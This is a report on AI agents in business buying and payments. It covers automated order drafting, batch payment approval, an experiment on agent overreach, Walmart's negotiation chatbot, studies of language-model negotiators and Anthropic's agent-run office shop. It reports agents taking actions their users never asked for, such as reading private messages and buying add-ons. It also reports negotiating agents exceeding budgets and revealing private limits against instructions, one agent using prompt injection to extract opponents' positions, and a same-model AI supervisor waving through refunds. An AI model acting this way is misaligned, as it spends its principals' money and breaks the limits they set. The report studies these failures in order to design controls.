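The drafting agent works from written instructions. It estimates how much the stores will sell before a delivery arrives, adds a safety margin and subtracts current stock. It then ranks suppliers, weighting reliability at 40%, price at 35% and delivery time at 25%. The agent flags an item for review if forecast confidence is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average.

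A sample draft from March 2026 contains $30,203 of orders. The usual rice supplier had a reliability score of only 0.71, so the agent flagged the item and chose another supplier at a 10.9% higher price, which added $770 to the bill. A manager who knows the usual supplier has fixed its delivery problems could save that money. The agent also flagged avocados, because a promotion had pushed demand 52% above average.

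These flags direct the manager to items where the system's own data show a problem, but they can't reveal facts missing from the data. The draft also includes 2,400 kilograms of unflagged tomatoes from a supplier with a reliability score of 0.94. If a flood had closed the road from the farm that morning, the score would still have been 0.94. Flowr sends each task to several language models and uses another to combine their answers, but this doesn't help if none of them has information about the closure.

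Bandara and colleagues measured only a few results. Supply chain managers rated the draft orders 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and usability. Another agent's plans for distributing stock to stores scored 4.6 and reduced vehicle distance by 16% compared with manual planning. The paper also describes less coordination work and a better match between supply and demand, but gives no figures for either. It does not report how often managers changed a draft, or what happened to profit, waste or empty shelves. The ratings show that experienced people found the orders convincing, but do not establish that the orders were good or that reviewing them improved them.

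The description is also unclear about whether orders wait for the manager's approval. In one passage, the system confirms no supplier order without explicit human approval. In another, the drafting agent passes orders to the manager and to the agent that sends them to suppliers at the same time. If the sending agent doesn't wait, the manager may be reviewing an order that already binds the chain. A company installing such a system should make sure the software cannot send an order before the manager approves it.

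### Deciding which overrides to allow

A good test for an override is whether the manager has relevant information that the system doesn't have. Knowing that the local school is closed next week is a good reason to change an order, unless the forecast already includes the school calendar. Thinking that an order contains too much milk may be a reason to check for a typing error, but otherwise it is just the manager's forecast against the system's. Managers can apply this test only if they can see what the system used, so each line of a draft order should show the main data behind it.

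A company could let staff make small changes to orders without giving a reason, record the changes and check later which kinds helped. Requiring a reason for every change would go too far. The supermarket managers might not have named handling costs if asked why they moved their orders, and a chain that rejected unexplained changes would have lost the pattern of changes that it used to improve its software.

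That check requires some evidence of what would have happened without the change. The car-parts retailer got this evidence by following its tool in a random share of stores. A company could similarly keep the system's original order for a small random share of unexplained overrides, but it should exempt changes based on a definite fact, such as a product recall. If one kind of override keeps helping, the company can look for the missing information and add it to the system. It can also stop staff from making the kinds of override that keep losing money.

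Facts such as the flooded road will still have to come from people. A manager who has to check a draft of several hundred items line by line will probably start skimming. The software could ask the manager beforehand whether anything unusual is happening that week and apply the answer to every order it affects.

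## Payments that software prepares and people approve

A store manager who changes a draft order does so before the company has committed to anything, but by the time someone approves a payment, the company usually already owes the money. Payment approval mainly guards against errors and fraud, and software now does much of the preparation.

In August 2026, Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing company spending, announced that its Payment Batch Creation Agent had run 14 batches of payments in its first five weeks in production. The batches held 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million. People used to check each invoice, confirm that it matched what the company had approved and group the payments by hand, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. The agent now does all of this, but a person or a separate system must approve the release of the money.

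Coupa wrote in its announcement that the agent "autonomously ran" the batches but did not mention who released the money. A brochure for Coupa's payments product partly answers this: customers approve each batch under their delegation-of-authority rules, and the software then runs it. If a person gives that approval, the agent is on the same step of the commitment ladder as software that drafts an order and waits for approval. If another program gives it, perhaps nobody looks at the payments until after they are made.

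Coupa published no error rate, so the figures show how much the agent handled but not how well. Coupa also didn't say whether the payments went to suppliers or to employees claiming expenses, and its product library, *Real Data. Real AI. Real Results*, lists a separate batch agent for each. Coupa said one company spent about $27 on AI credits and saved $2,000 in staff costs in a single week. *Coupa launches largest AI release for procurement teams* (Bacudo, 2026) attributes all of these figures to one customer, which is plausible, though Coupa's wording doesn't confirm it.

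### Matching an invoice to its order and delivery record

Before paying a supplier's invoice, a company normally compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record. Accountants call this a three-way match. Suppose the factory from the earlier example ordered its 500 pump seals from vendor B for $9,750 including delivery, or $19.50 each. Only 480 arrive, and the vendor bills for all 500.

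| Record | Who creates it | Seals | Value at $19.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer | 500 | $9,750 |
| Delivery record | Warehouse staff | 480 | $9,360 |
| Invoice | Vendor | 500 | $9,750 |

The invoice matches the order, so a clerk who compared only those two would overpay by $390. The delivery record shows the shortage, and the software then holds the invoice until somebody gets the missing seals or a corrected bill. Most companies also set a tolerance so that a difference of a few dollars doesn't delay a payment.

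Ordinary software can match the three records when they all use the same order number and units. An AI model helps when they don't, for example when the vendor's PDF lists five boxes and the order lists 500 pieces. AI can also help when a record is missing. SAP, a large maker of business software, offers an agent that detects missing delivery records and prompts the staff who should have received the goods. However, a supervisor may confirm a delivery just to clear the reminder, in which case the software compares the vendor's claim with a guess.

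A perfect match can still lead to a bad payment. If an agent mistakenly orders 5,000 seals and the vendor delivers and bills for 5,000, all three records agree. Matching protects the company from vendors who bill for something other than what it ordered, but not from mistakes in the order itself.

It also doesn't show whether the money is going to the right bank account. U.S. Bank describes a client that accepted requests by phone to change suppliers' account details. An employee noticed this, set up a false supplier and diverted payments to its account. The client recovered most of the money, but the bank says 53% of fraud victims recover nothing and another 32% recover only part. In *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here* (Lombardo, 2026), Coupa's product chief describes a separate agent that screens suppliers' banking documents for signs of manipulation before an account goes live. That should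 help against doctored documents, but a fraudster can also submit a genuine document for their own account.

### What one approval of 171 payments can catch

Coupa's totals average about 171 payments and $1.4 million per batch, or roughly $8,400 per payment. A person who approves a batch of that size approves all of its payments in one decision.

Weel's *How do I approve a batch payment*, a help page from another seller of spending software, shows what that decision can look like. The approver sees the account the money will come from, the batch's due date, and each invoice's supplier, owner, number, due date, account details and amount. The approver can remove invoices from the batch, then ticks a box to confirm that the details are correct and approves the total. Weel tells approvers that they are releasing funds, not approving invoices, because somebody has already approved each invoice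 separately.

An approver who spends ten minutes on an average Coupa batch has 3.5 seconds for each payment. That is enough time to notice an empty bank account, a wrong payment date, an unfamiliar name or an amount with too many zeros, but not to open an invoice. The batch total doesn't help much either, because a false payment of $8,400 changes it by only 0.6%. If one payment in 200 were wrong, and errors occurred at random, about 58% of batches this size would contain at least one error.

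Some systems add a control total, a sum that somebody calculates separately from the invoices. Infor's *Options for invoice release and approval* describes a setting that lets staff release a batch only if the control total matches the total of its invoices. This catches an invoice entered twice or with a mistyped amount, but not one with the right amount and the wrong bank details.

Checking every payment may cost less than it seems. If a clerk spends one minute on each payment, a batch takes just under three hours, and 14 batches in five weeks take about eight hours a week. If the figures all come from one customer and an hour of the clerk's time costs $50, checking costs $400 a week, out of the $2,000 the company saved in the week it reported. A minute is long enough to compare an account number with the one the company used last time, but not to phone the supplier.

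Software makers mostly promote approving payments in bulk. Procurify's *Bulk Approve Payments* advertises approving up to 100 payments at a time as a "one-click operation", although its preview includes invoice numbers. U.S. Bank's *Approve Batch*, a demonstration screen for its cash-management service, describes approval as the best protection against fraud, then gives a hint to click Select All and then Approve. The hint is there to move the demonstration along, but a tired clerk could approve real payments with the same two clicks.

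A quick batch approval is reasonable when people have already examined the invoices carefully, as Weel assumes. It is a much weaker check when agents have read the invoices, matched them and chosen the accounts, because the approver may be the only person who has looked at the payments. Microsoft's Payables Agent drafts invoices from incoming email. Microsoft warns users that the agent can't understand business context as people can, and tells them to review every draft before approving it. Users may not follow that instruction.

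### An experiment on three ways of giving permission

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people stop an agent that overreaches. An agent overreaches when it makes a commitment that the person it acts for would have refused or wanted to be asked about. Yan instead counted any action that the person's assigned task didn't require, which is easier to score.

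The 113 participants were US residents from outside the software industry, recruited online and paid $10. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of sorting email, getting to the airport and planning a trip. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it: calling the airport, buying $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly about the trip, deleting an old timesheet, viewing the user's bank transactions, and viewing the user's private messages.

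Participants worked under one of three designs. In the first, they allowed or denied every action. In the second, an AI model reviewed the actions, let eight run and referred ten to the participant. In the third, participants began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

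| Design | People | Overreach blocked | Requests per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setup |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, advance rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People who set rules let through about 1.4 more of the seven actions than people who approved each one. They received fewer requests, but the estimated saving in total time was too uncertain to show that it was real. Nearly all required actions went ahead in all three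 designs, so the better results didn't come from people refusing everything.

The automated reviewer blocked nothing itself and referred all seven overreaching actions to the participant, so every refusal came from a person, as in the first design. Those participants handled ten requests instead of 18 and still blocked slightly less. Having fewer requests therefore didn't make people visibly more careful, although 18 requests in about two minutes is a light load compared with a payment batch.

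### Why the rules blocked so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions for later. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to participants as requests, and they approved 133. In all, 148 overreaching actions ran under this design, and people had approved all but 15 of them when asked.

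They also said yes more often than people in the other two groups did to the same requests:

| Overreaching action | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

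The last column slightly overstates the difference, because people who chose "never" had already excluded requests they would probably have refused. But this can't explain the whole difference. Under advance rules, 60% of all overreaching actions ran, whether or not they produced a request, compared with 40% when people were asked to approve each action.

Yan attributes this to the difference between stating a preference and committing to a decision. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious middle option, and when the moment came people often agreed. They had a reason to postpone, because the categories were broad. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride they needed, while "allow" would have paid for the lounge pass. Yet 23 of the 35 also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing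 useful, though they couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

It is unclear why people who had set rules approved so much more of the requests they received. Approval fatigue, the tendency to stop thinking about repeated requests, doesn't explain the difference in this session, because the group with the most requests approved the smallest share. It might matter over weeks of use. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment couldn't test that.

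Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Many travellers would be glad to have an assistant call to confirm their flight, even if they hadn't asked. Excluding that call, people asked to approve each action still let through 32% of the remaining overreach. Before the session, Yan had asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. The rules group later received 56 requests for things they had answered "never" to, and approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or approved without thinking about it.

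All three groups, including the one that blocked the least, reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them. So a company can't judge its approval process by asking the approvers whether it works.

### From private users to finance staff

The experiment was a single session of about 11 minutes, with an invented trip and no real money. Late in recruitment, Yan assigned all new participants to the advance-rules group to even out the numbers, so assignment was not strictly random. Among the 94 people who joined before that, the gaps were larger (25.0 points against approving each action and 19.0 against automated review), but only 16 of them had set rules. Because the three designs differ in several ways, the results can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

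Yan also assigned the correct category to every action beforehand, an advantage the rules would not have in a working system. In a separate test of a prototype that uses an AI model to sort software tools into categories, simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to finance staff. A payables clerk has a written policy, a spending limit and a manager who may ask about a payment later. The clerk also checks payments against records, and whether an invoice matches its order is a clearer question than whether a traveller would like insurance. A controller usually writes the rules for the whole company, and they specify amounts and suppliers, which makes them much narrower than "spend money".

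Other differences make the clerk's job harder. Seven of Yan's 18 actions went too far, so participants met something doubtful every few actions. A clerk may approve hundreds of good payments before a bad one appears, which gives them little reason to keep looking for errors. Clerks also face deadline pressure that the participants didn't. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about breast scans were also trained professionals, and their experience only partly protected them.

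I expect the finding about "ask" to hold in companies. A policy that sends every payment over $5,000 to a manager stops only the payments the manager refuses, however strict it looks. The gap between feeling in control and being in control seems just as likely to appear in companies. Neither Yan's experiment nor Coupa's figures can show whether trained staff would approve 40% of bad payments or 4%.

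### Turning approval into a real decision

Yan suggests replacing broad rules with narrower ones, so that repeated approvals for one recipient could become a standing permission for that recipient. Companies already have a rule of this kind in the three-way match. They agree in advance to pay a supplier, at the account they used last time, for what they ordered and received. This settles most invoices and leaves the unusual ones for a person. Several vendors now sell products that make similar checks. Zip offers agents that flag changed prices, duplicate charges and doubtful bank accounts. BILL, a payments company, now shows its warnings while the approver is still deciding. It says it flagged about $1.5 billion in mistaken or unusual payments in its last financial year, but this figure can't serve as an error rate because it combines the two.

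Suppose the software flags 20 of the 171 payments in an average Coupa batch: those to new suppliers, those with changed account details, those that failed the match and the few largest. Spending five minutes on each would take 100 minutes, less time than spending one minute on every payment in the batch. The approver can use the time to phone a supplier, on a number the company already had, and ask whether it changed banks. The other 151 payments can go out under the matching rule, with the approver checking a small random sample in case the flags missed something. A program separate from the agent that built the batch should choose the 20, for the same reason that companies separate duties among people. An independent check can also reduce the number of requests that reach a person.

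Each of the 20 needs its evidence beside it. An account number alone means nothing to most approvers, but they can question a change if they see the old and new numbers together, with the date and the name of whoever requested it. If the evidence is in another system, a busy approver will probably guess. Even with the evidence on screen, a batch that arrives at four o'clock for a five o'clock bank deadline leaves no time for a phone call.

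Approvers also need a practical way to refuse a payment. Under Infor's batch release, staff can't release one invoice separately from its batch, so refusing one doubtful $8,400 payment would hold up payments to 170 other suppliers. Oracle's *How Payment Approval Is Processed* describes a better arrangement, in which approvers can remove single payments and approve the rest. Weel also allows this, but a batch goes through automatically if its only approver also created it, unless the company has turned on a setting that prevents self-approval.

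A company can test its approvers by planting errors, such as a changed account number or an invoice for goods that never arrived, in payment batches that the bank connection is set to block. If approvers catch most of the errors, the company can reasonably count approval as one of its controls. If they miss half, adding a second approver who spends the same ten minutes on the same screen is unlikely to fix the problem.

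## Walmart's automated negotiations with small suppliers

Walmart lets a chatbot agree on contract terms with suppliers, which goes a step beyond software that prepares payments for a person to approve. The main account is *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, which Van Hoek, DeWitt, Lacity and Johnson published in Harvard Business Review in 2022. DeWitt and Johnson worked at Walmart. Van Hoek and Lacity teach at the University of Arkansas's Walton College, which also trains Walmart executives, so the account is well informed but not independent.

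The chatbot comes from Pactum, which launched in 2019 and had raised more than $100 million by June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pactum raises $54M for its procurement automation platform* (2025).

### Why Walmart started with small suppliers

Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), which quotes the Harvard Business Review results, describes a three-month pilot involving five buyers and staff from Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. The suppliers provided things Walmart uses itself, such as shopping carts and fleet services. They had signed standard terms, often without negotiating.

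Big companies typically bargain only with their major suppliers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, also by Van Hoek and Lacity, puts these at about 20% of suppliers, receiving about 80% of the money. Buyers ignore the rest because bargaining with them can cost more than it saves. If a buyer whose time costs $50 an hour spends two working days getting 1.5% off a $50,000 contract, the company saves $750 in the first year but spends $800 on the buyer. A chatbot can handle each additional negotiation at almost no cost.

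The risks were also small. The chatbot negotiated with existing suppliers, so it didn't have to judge whether an unknown vendor was reliable or whether a store needed more carts. If negotiations failed, the old contract presumably continued.

### What people settled before the chat began

Buyers and the heads of business units chose which suppliers to approach and which trades Walmart would accept. Walmart might pay sooner in return for a lower price, or offer the supplier a chance to sell more products. It might also agree to give 60 days' written notice before ending a contract, replacing a clause that let it leave at any time. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from the supply-chain association ASCM, describes precise limits on what the chatbot could concede.

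The chatbot then presented the alternatives to a person at the supplier. In an invented example, a cart repairer who waits 30 days for payment could choose payment in 15 days with a 2% discount, or payment in 45 days at the current price. If Walmart's staff had set 1% as the minimum discount for faster payment, the software could accept a counteroffer of 1.5% but not 0.5%. The supplier could also leave the chat to think and come back later.

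Van Hoek calls this "controlled AI". Once the tool was running, the buyer was no longer involved. MIT Sloan Management Review describes the outcomes as deterministic, meaning that the rules determine the result for any given set of answers. Suppliers could still refuse a deal. Walmart's buyers exercised most of their control beforehand, by choosing the suppliers and limits. Pactum's current product sends anything outside the limits to the customer's staff, according to the company's *Capture savings*.

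Companies using similar tools differ on when a person must approve a deal. MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes Walmart negotiating replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, while at the shipping company Maersk a person approves the final agreement. On the commitment ladder, Walmart's tool commits within limits, while Maersk's prepares a deal and waits for approval.

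### The pilot and the later figures

Walmart invited 100 suppliers and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 of them, against a target of 20. Later reports give higher figures, but they describe a wider rollout that included the United States, Chile and South Africa.

| | Pilot in Canada | Later rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement reached | 64% of suppliers invited | 68% of suppliers approached |
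| Average saving | 1.5% | 3% |
| Payment terms | Extended to an average of 35 days | No matching figure |
| Average time to agree | 11 days | No matching figure |

The rise from 64% to 68% doesn't show that the chatbot improved, because the countries and types of purchase changed too. The 3% savings figure comes from Pactum, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review puts Walmart's chatbot savings at 7% to 10% after further expansion. None of these figures comes from comparing the suppliers with similar ones that Walmart didn't approach. The car-parts retailer made that kind of comparison when it tested its merchants' decisions.

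The 35-day payment figure is easy to misread. If a supplier was previously paid after 20 days, extending the terms *to* 35 days adds 15 days to the wait, while extending them *by* 35 days makes the wait 55 days. Pactum uses the second meaning when it advertises a "35-day payment term extension with 68% supplier agreement", and it combines that figure with an agreement rate from the later rollout.

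Pactum is also the only source for other notable figures. In its 2025 funding announcement, it said its largest deal was worth $140.5 million and its fastest took 87 seconds from negotiation to signature. It did not link either deal to Walmart. A contract's size is weak evidence of how much the software decided, since an agent could settle just one payment clause in a large contract.

### What the savings figures leave out

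A discount is worth less if the supplier recovers the money elsewhere. If the cart repairer takes 1.5% off $100,000 of work a year, Walmart saves $1,500, but a new $150 call-out fee would cancel that saving after ten visits. Slower repairs could cost more than the fee, and a supplier who stops bidding leaves Walmart with fewer choices next time. The published results cover agreement, price, payment terms and speed, all of which Walmart could measure on the day of the deal. To find the full cost, Walmart would have to track delivery, extra charges and supplier departures for a year or more, preferably comparing the results with those for suppliers the chatbot had not yet approached.

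Longer payment terms move a cost from Walmart to the supplier. A firm that sells Walmart $100,000 of services a year and waits 35 extra days has about $9,600 more tied up in unpaid invoices. If it borrows at 10%, that costs $960 a year, or almost a fifth of its profit if it earns 5% on those sales. If the wait grows only from 20 days to 35, the cost is about $410. A large retailer can usually borrow more cheaply than a small repair firm, so the supplier may lose more from the change than Walmart gains.

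A supplier short of cash may be able to get paid sooner through a Walmart program in which suppliers offer a discount on an invoice in return for early payment. Walmart says the accepted rates are often cheaper than short-term borrowing, but it doesn't guarantee that it will accept an offer.

Suppliers seemed to like the chatbot. In follow-up surveys cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, 67% found it easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. Pactum claims that 82% of suppliers in a Walmart campaign preferred it to a human negotiator. But suppliers who depend on Walmart's business have a reason to answer politely, and they could like the process and still get worse terms.

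Supporters of automated negotiation reply that nobody had been bargaining with most of these firms. Procurement Magazine (2026) makes this argument, and Van Hoek describes suppliers who previously had to accept Walmart's terms. This is a strong reply to the fear that software displaces a buyer's judgment, because no buyer was using judgment on these contracts. It's a weaker defence of the results for suppliers, because a firm that nobody negotiates with isn't asked for a discount either. The chatbot can make such a firm better off if the firm can refuse every option and keep its old contract without penalty. A firm that suspects it will lose Walmart's business by refusing is less free to refuse.

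### From negotiating terms to placing orders

By 2026, Pactum was selling software for much more than renegotiating old contracts. In March, Pactum (2026) launched an agent that checks purchase requests against company policy and looks for chances to negotiate. In October, Pactum (2026) added one that takes in the requests. Pactum now offers "digital workers" that check a request, find a supplier, negotiate and place the order (*Indirect procurement Run autonomously*). The company reports more than 50 large customers, including Walmart, and $55 billion of spending on its platform.

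Pactum's wider product lacks some of the protections that made the pilot safe. If a negotiation over an existing contract fails, the old terms can remain in place, but a mistaken order creates a new debt. All six of Pactum's digital workers also follow the same rulebook, which weakens any separation of duties between them. Pactum says customers' staff set the strategy, limits and approvals, but the protection this gives depends on whether they require approval before an order goes out.

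### Language models that bargain without a script

A language model can write its own arguments and offers, so it can handle a supplier who raises something the script doesn't cover. But it can also accept an offer that its instructions forbid. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports how often models did this in a simulated supply chain.

A seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for $60. The two agents negotiated a quantity q and a total payment T. Only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40; the seller knew that each was equally likely. Demand also varied around its average, with a standard deviation of 10. The profits were:

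- Buyer: 60 × expected sales − T
- Seller: T − 30 × q

If the high-demand buyer orders 80 units, demand will fall short of that about half the time, so it can expect to sell about 76 units and bring in $4,561. The seller spends $2,400. Any payment between those amounts leaves both sides with a profit, so they are bargaining over the $2,161 in between. A buyer that assumes it will sell all 80 units expects $4,800, and might agree to pay $4,700 and lose an average of $139.

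The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Liang and Xu compared their bargaining with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side updates its beliefs sensibly from the other's offers and, given those beliefs, neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. In equilibrium, when the buyer opens, its first offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that settles the deal in round two. Equilibrium play averages 1.25 rounds across the conditions tested.

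In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and took an average of 2.98 rounds.

| Model group | Examples | Deals that lost money for one side | Average rounds | Share of possible profit achieved, ignoring delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% |
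| Middle | GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 2.93 | 96.4% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-14B | 19.2% | 2.75 | 91.0% |

Every agent had instructions to refuse a loss. Most of the losing deals came from two baseline models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o mini was involved in losing deals 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20.0% of the time. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, can reason this way, and its rate was 2.9%. In about four-fifths of the losing deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue, which is harder to calculate than the seller's cost.

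The flagship models had no failures in 720 negotiations, but their true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, one side lost money in three of 1,440 deals, all with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the seller. At that rate, a company that closes 10,000 contracts a year would see about 20 such deals.

The wasted time is harder to interpret. The experiment reduced a deal's value with each extra round. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in round three kept 81% of its value. After this penalty, the agents achieved 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% at the equilibrium. But a round between two models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test. The best models also bargained longest and found better quantities. Extra rounds would matter more if a manager had to review each one.

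### Agents that broke budgets or paid above the list price

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a simpler limit, a budget that buyer agents were told not to exceed. The buyer agents bargained with seller agents over real products, including phones, cars and homes. Both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. They ran nine models on 50 products at five budget levels, from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

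Overall, Qwen2.5-7B broke its budget 11.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 6.3%. Stronger models did better, but OpenAI's o3 still did so 2.7% of the time. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the study, gives the example of an agent that had $500 for a phone and paid $900. All the breaches came when the budget was below the retail price, where the correct response was often to walk away. Some weaker models acting as buyers also kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks.

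Generous budgets caused a different error, in which some buying agents paid more than the retail price even though they knew what it was. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller used that figure as the starting price.

Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and Zhu and colleagues deliberately did little to improve the instructions they gave the models. The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to how a system on sale in late 2026 would perform. Both studies also left out the outside checks a company would normally add, so their results show what those checks need to catch.

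### What a fixed limit can stop

A budget written in an agent's instructions works only if the agent obeys it. Ordinary software that compares each proposed deal with the budget can block the $900 phone every time, whichever model negotiated it. The check has to run before the agent sends its acceptance.

Such a check enforces only the terms that someone has put into it. Suppose the pump-seal factory lets an agent pay up to $10,000 for 500 seals, within the buyer's delegation of authority:

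| Proposed deal | Does the limit stop it? |
|---|---|
| $10,400 delivered | Yes |
| $9,600 plus $640 freight | Only if it covers the delivered price |
| $9,500 delivered, two weeks too late | Only if the factory also set a delivery deadline |
| $9,990 delivered, from a vendor that would have taken $9,750 | No |

The last deal is an ordinary bad bargain. A test for losses would also miss a bad bargain in Liang and Xu's game, where a buyer that pays $4,500 for the 80 units makes a profit of $61 and leaves the other $2,100 to the seller. The split depends partly on the model. When flagship models from different companies negotiated with each other, Gemini 3 Pro captured 67% of the profit as a buyer, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. A company could catch some poor bargains by comparing each price with past orders and other quotes, and sending the outliers to a human buyer.

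The negotiating agent can also be tricked into revealing its limit. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one successful agent planted instructions in its messages (prompt injection) to make opponents reveal their private positions. The factory could give the negotiating agent only a target of $9,500 and keep the $10,000 ceiling in the separate program that checks the deal, so that the agent has no ceiling to reveal. If the vendor won't go below $9,800, the agent can bring that offer back to the buyer, who may know whether the plant can wait for a better one.

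## Shops and a café where AI agents did the buying

Walmart's chatbot could offer only trades that Walmart staff had approved, and only to suppliers they had picked. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, gives AI agents far more freedom. Its agents choose what a business sells, find the suppliers and set the prices, and in the later experiments they also pay. The company runs these businesses to learn how agents behave with real money, and it has given different agents different spending powers.

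| Experiment | AI models | How the agent could spend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.0 and 4.5 | No payment tool; a person checked each purchase |
| Wall Street Journal newsroom, late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4.5 | Orders of up to $80, reportedly |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Company card and a $100,000 cap; staff approved large purchases |
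| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Google's Gemini, then GPT-5.5 and a later OpenAI model | Its own accounts with suppliers; a budget of about $21,000 |

Stronger models have since appeared, so a current agent may avoid many of the mistakes these agents made. The experiments are still useful for seeing which mistakes each kind of limit could catch.

### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment at the AI company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent nicknamed Claudius decided what to stock, searched the web for suppliers and quoted prices to staff over Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic withheld a payment tool so the agent would have to check with a person before each purchase. In the first phase, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling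 the agent.

The shop lost money in that phase, and Anthropic traces the steepest fall to a batch of metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and the agent quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. A person checking the purchase might have missed the loss. If the agent had promised a cube for $50 and the supplier charged $70 (invented figures), the supplier's price could still be fair, and the person would see the loss only by comparing the two prices. The people running the test may also have let bad purchases through on purpose, to see what the agent would do.

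Giving the agent a missing fact didn't always help. A customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and the agent kept charging for it. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which sell online for $15, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. The agent then announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days.

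For the second phase, Anthropic changed the stock list so that it always showed what the shop had paid for each item. The agent could also compare prices and delivery times on suppliers' websites, and its instructions required this before it gave a customer a quote for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. It could also collect payment through a link before ordering, which protected the shop from customers who changed their minds.

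Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, even as the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the fixed procedures among the most effective changes. But the models had also improved, and staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed. None of the procedures required much insight into business, which is also why companies have long made buyers get a quote before promising a price.

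### An AI manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash, which set the agent's sales targets and had to approve its financial decisions. This looks like a version of separation of duties. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved.

But the AI manager granted about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and it refused more than 100. That ratio alone doesn't prove that it was lax, because many of the requests may have been reasonable. The refunds and store credits are stronger evidence. While discounts fell, the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and both cost the shop the whole price of an item rather than part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite the AI manager.

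The manager ran on the same model as the agent it supervised. A reviewer is useful only if it tends to be right when the first decision was wrong. Suppose the shop agent proposes 100 bad refunds. A reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, and which wrongly accepts 20% of bad refunds, would let 20 through. A second copy of the same model is likely to find a customer's story convincing for the same reason the first did, and in the worst case all 100 go through. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to treat customers as a kind friend would, and the manager had the same training.

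Another added agent, which designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, worked better. Many of these items sold at a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which let the original agent concentrate on food and drink. A second agent on the same model can therefore help by taking over part of the job, even if it is a poor judge of the first agent's decisions. Ordinary software could prevent sales at a loss by comparing each price with the recorded cost, and customers could not persuade it to make an exception.

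### The onion contract

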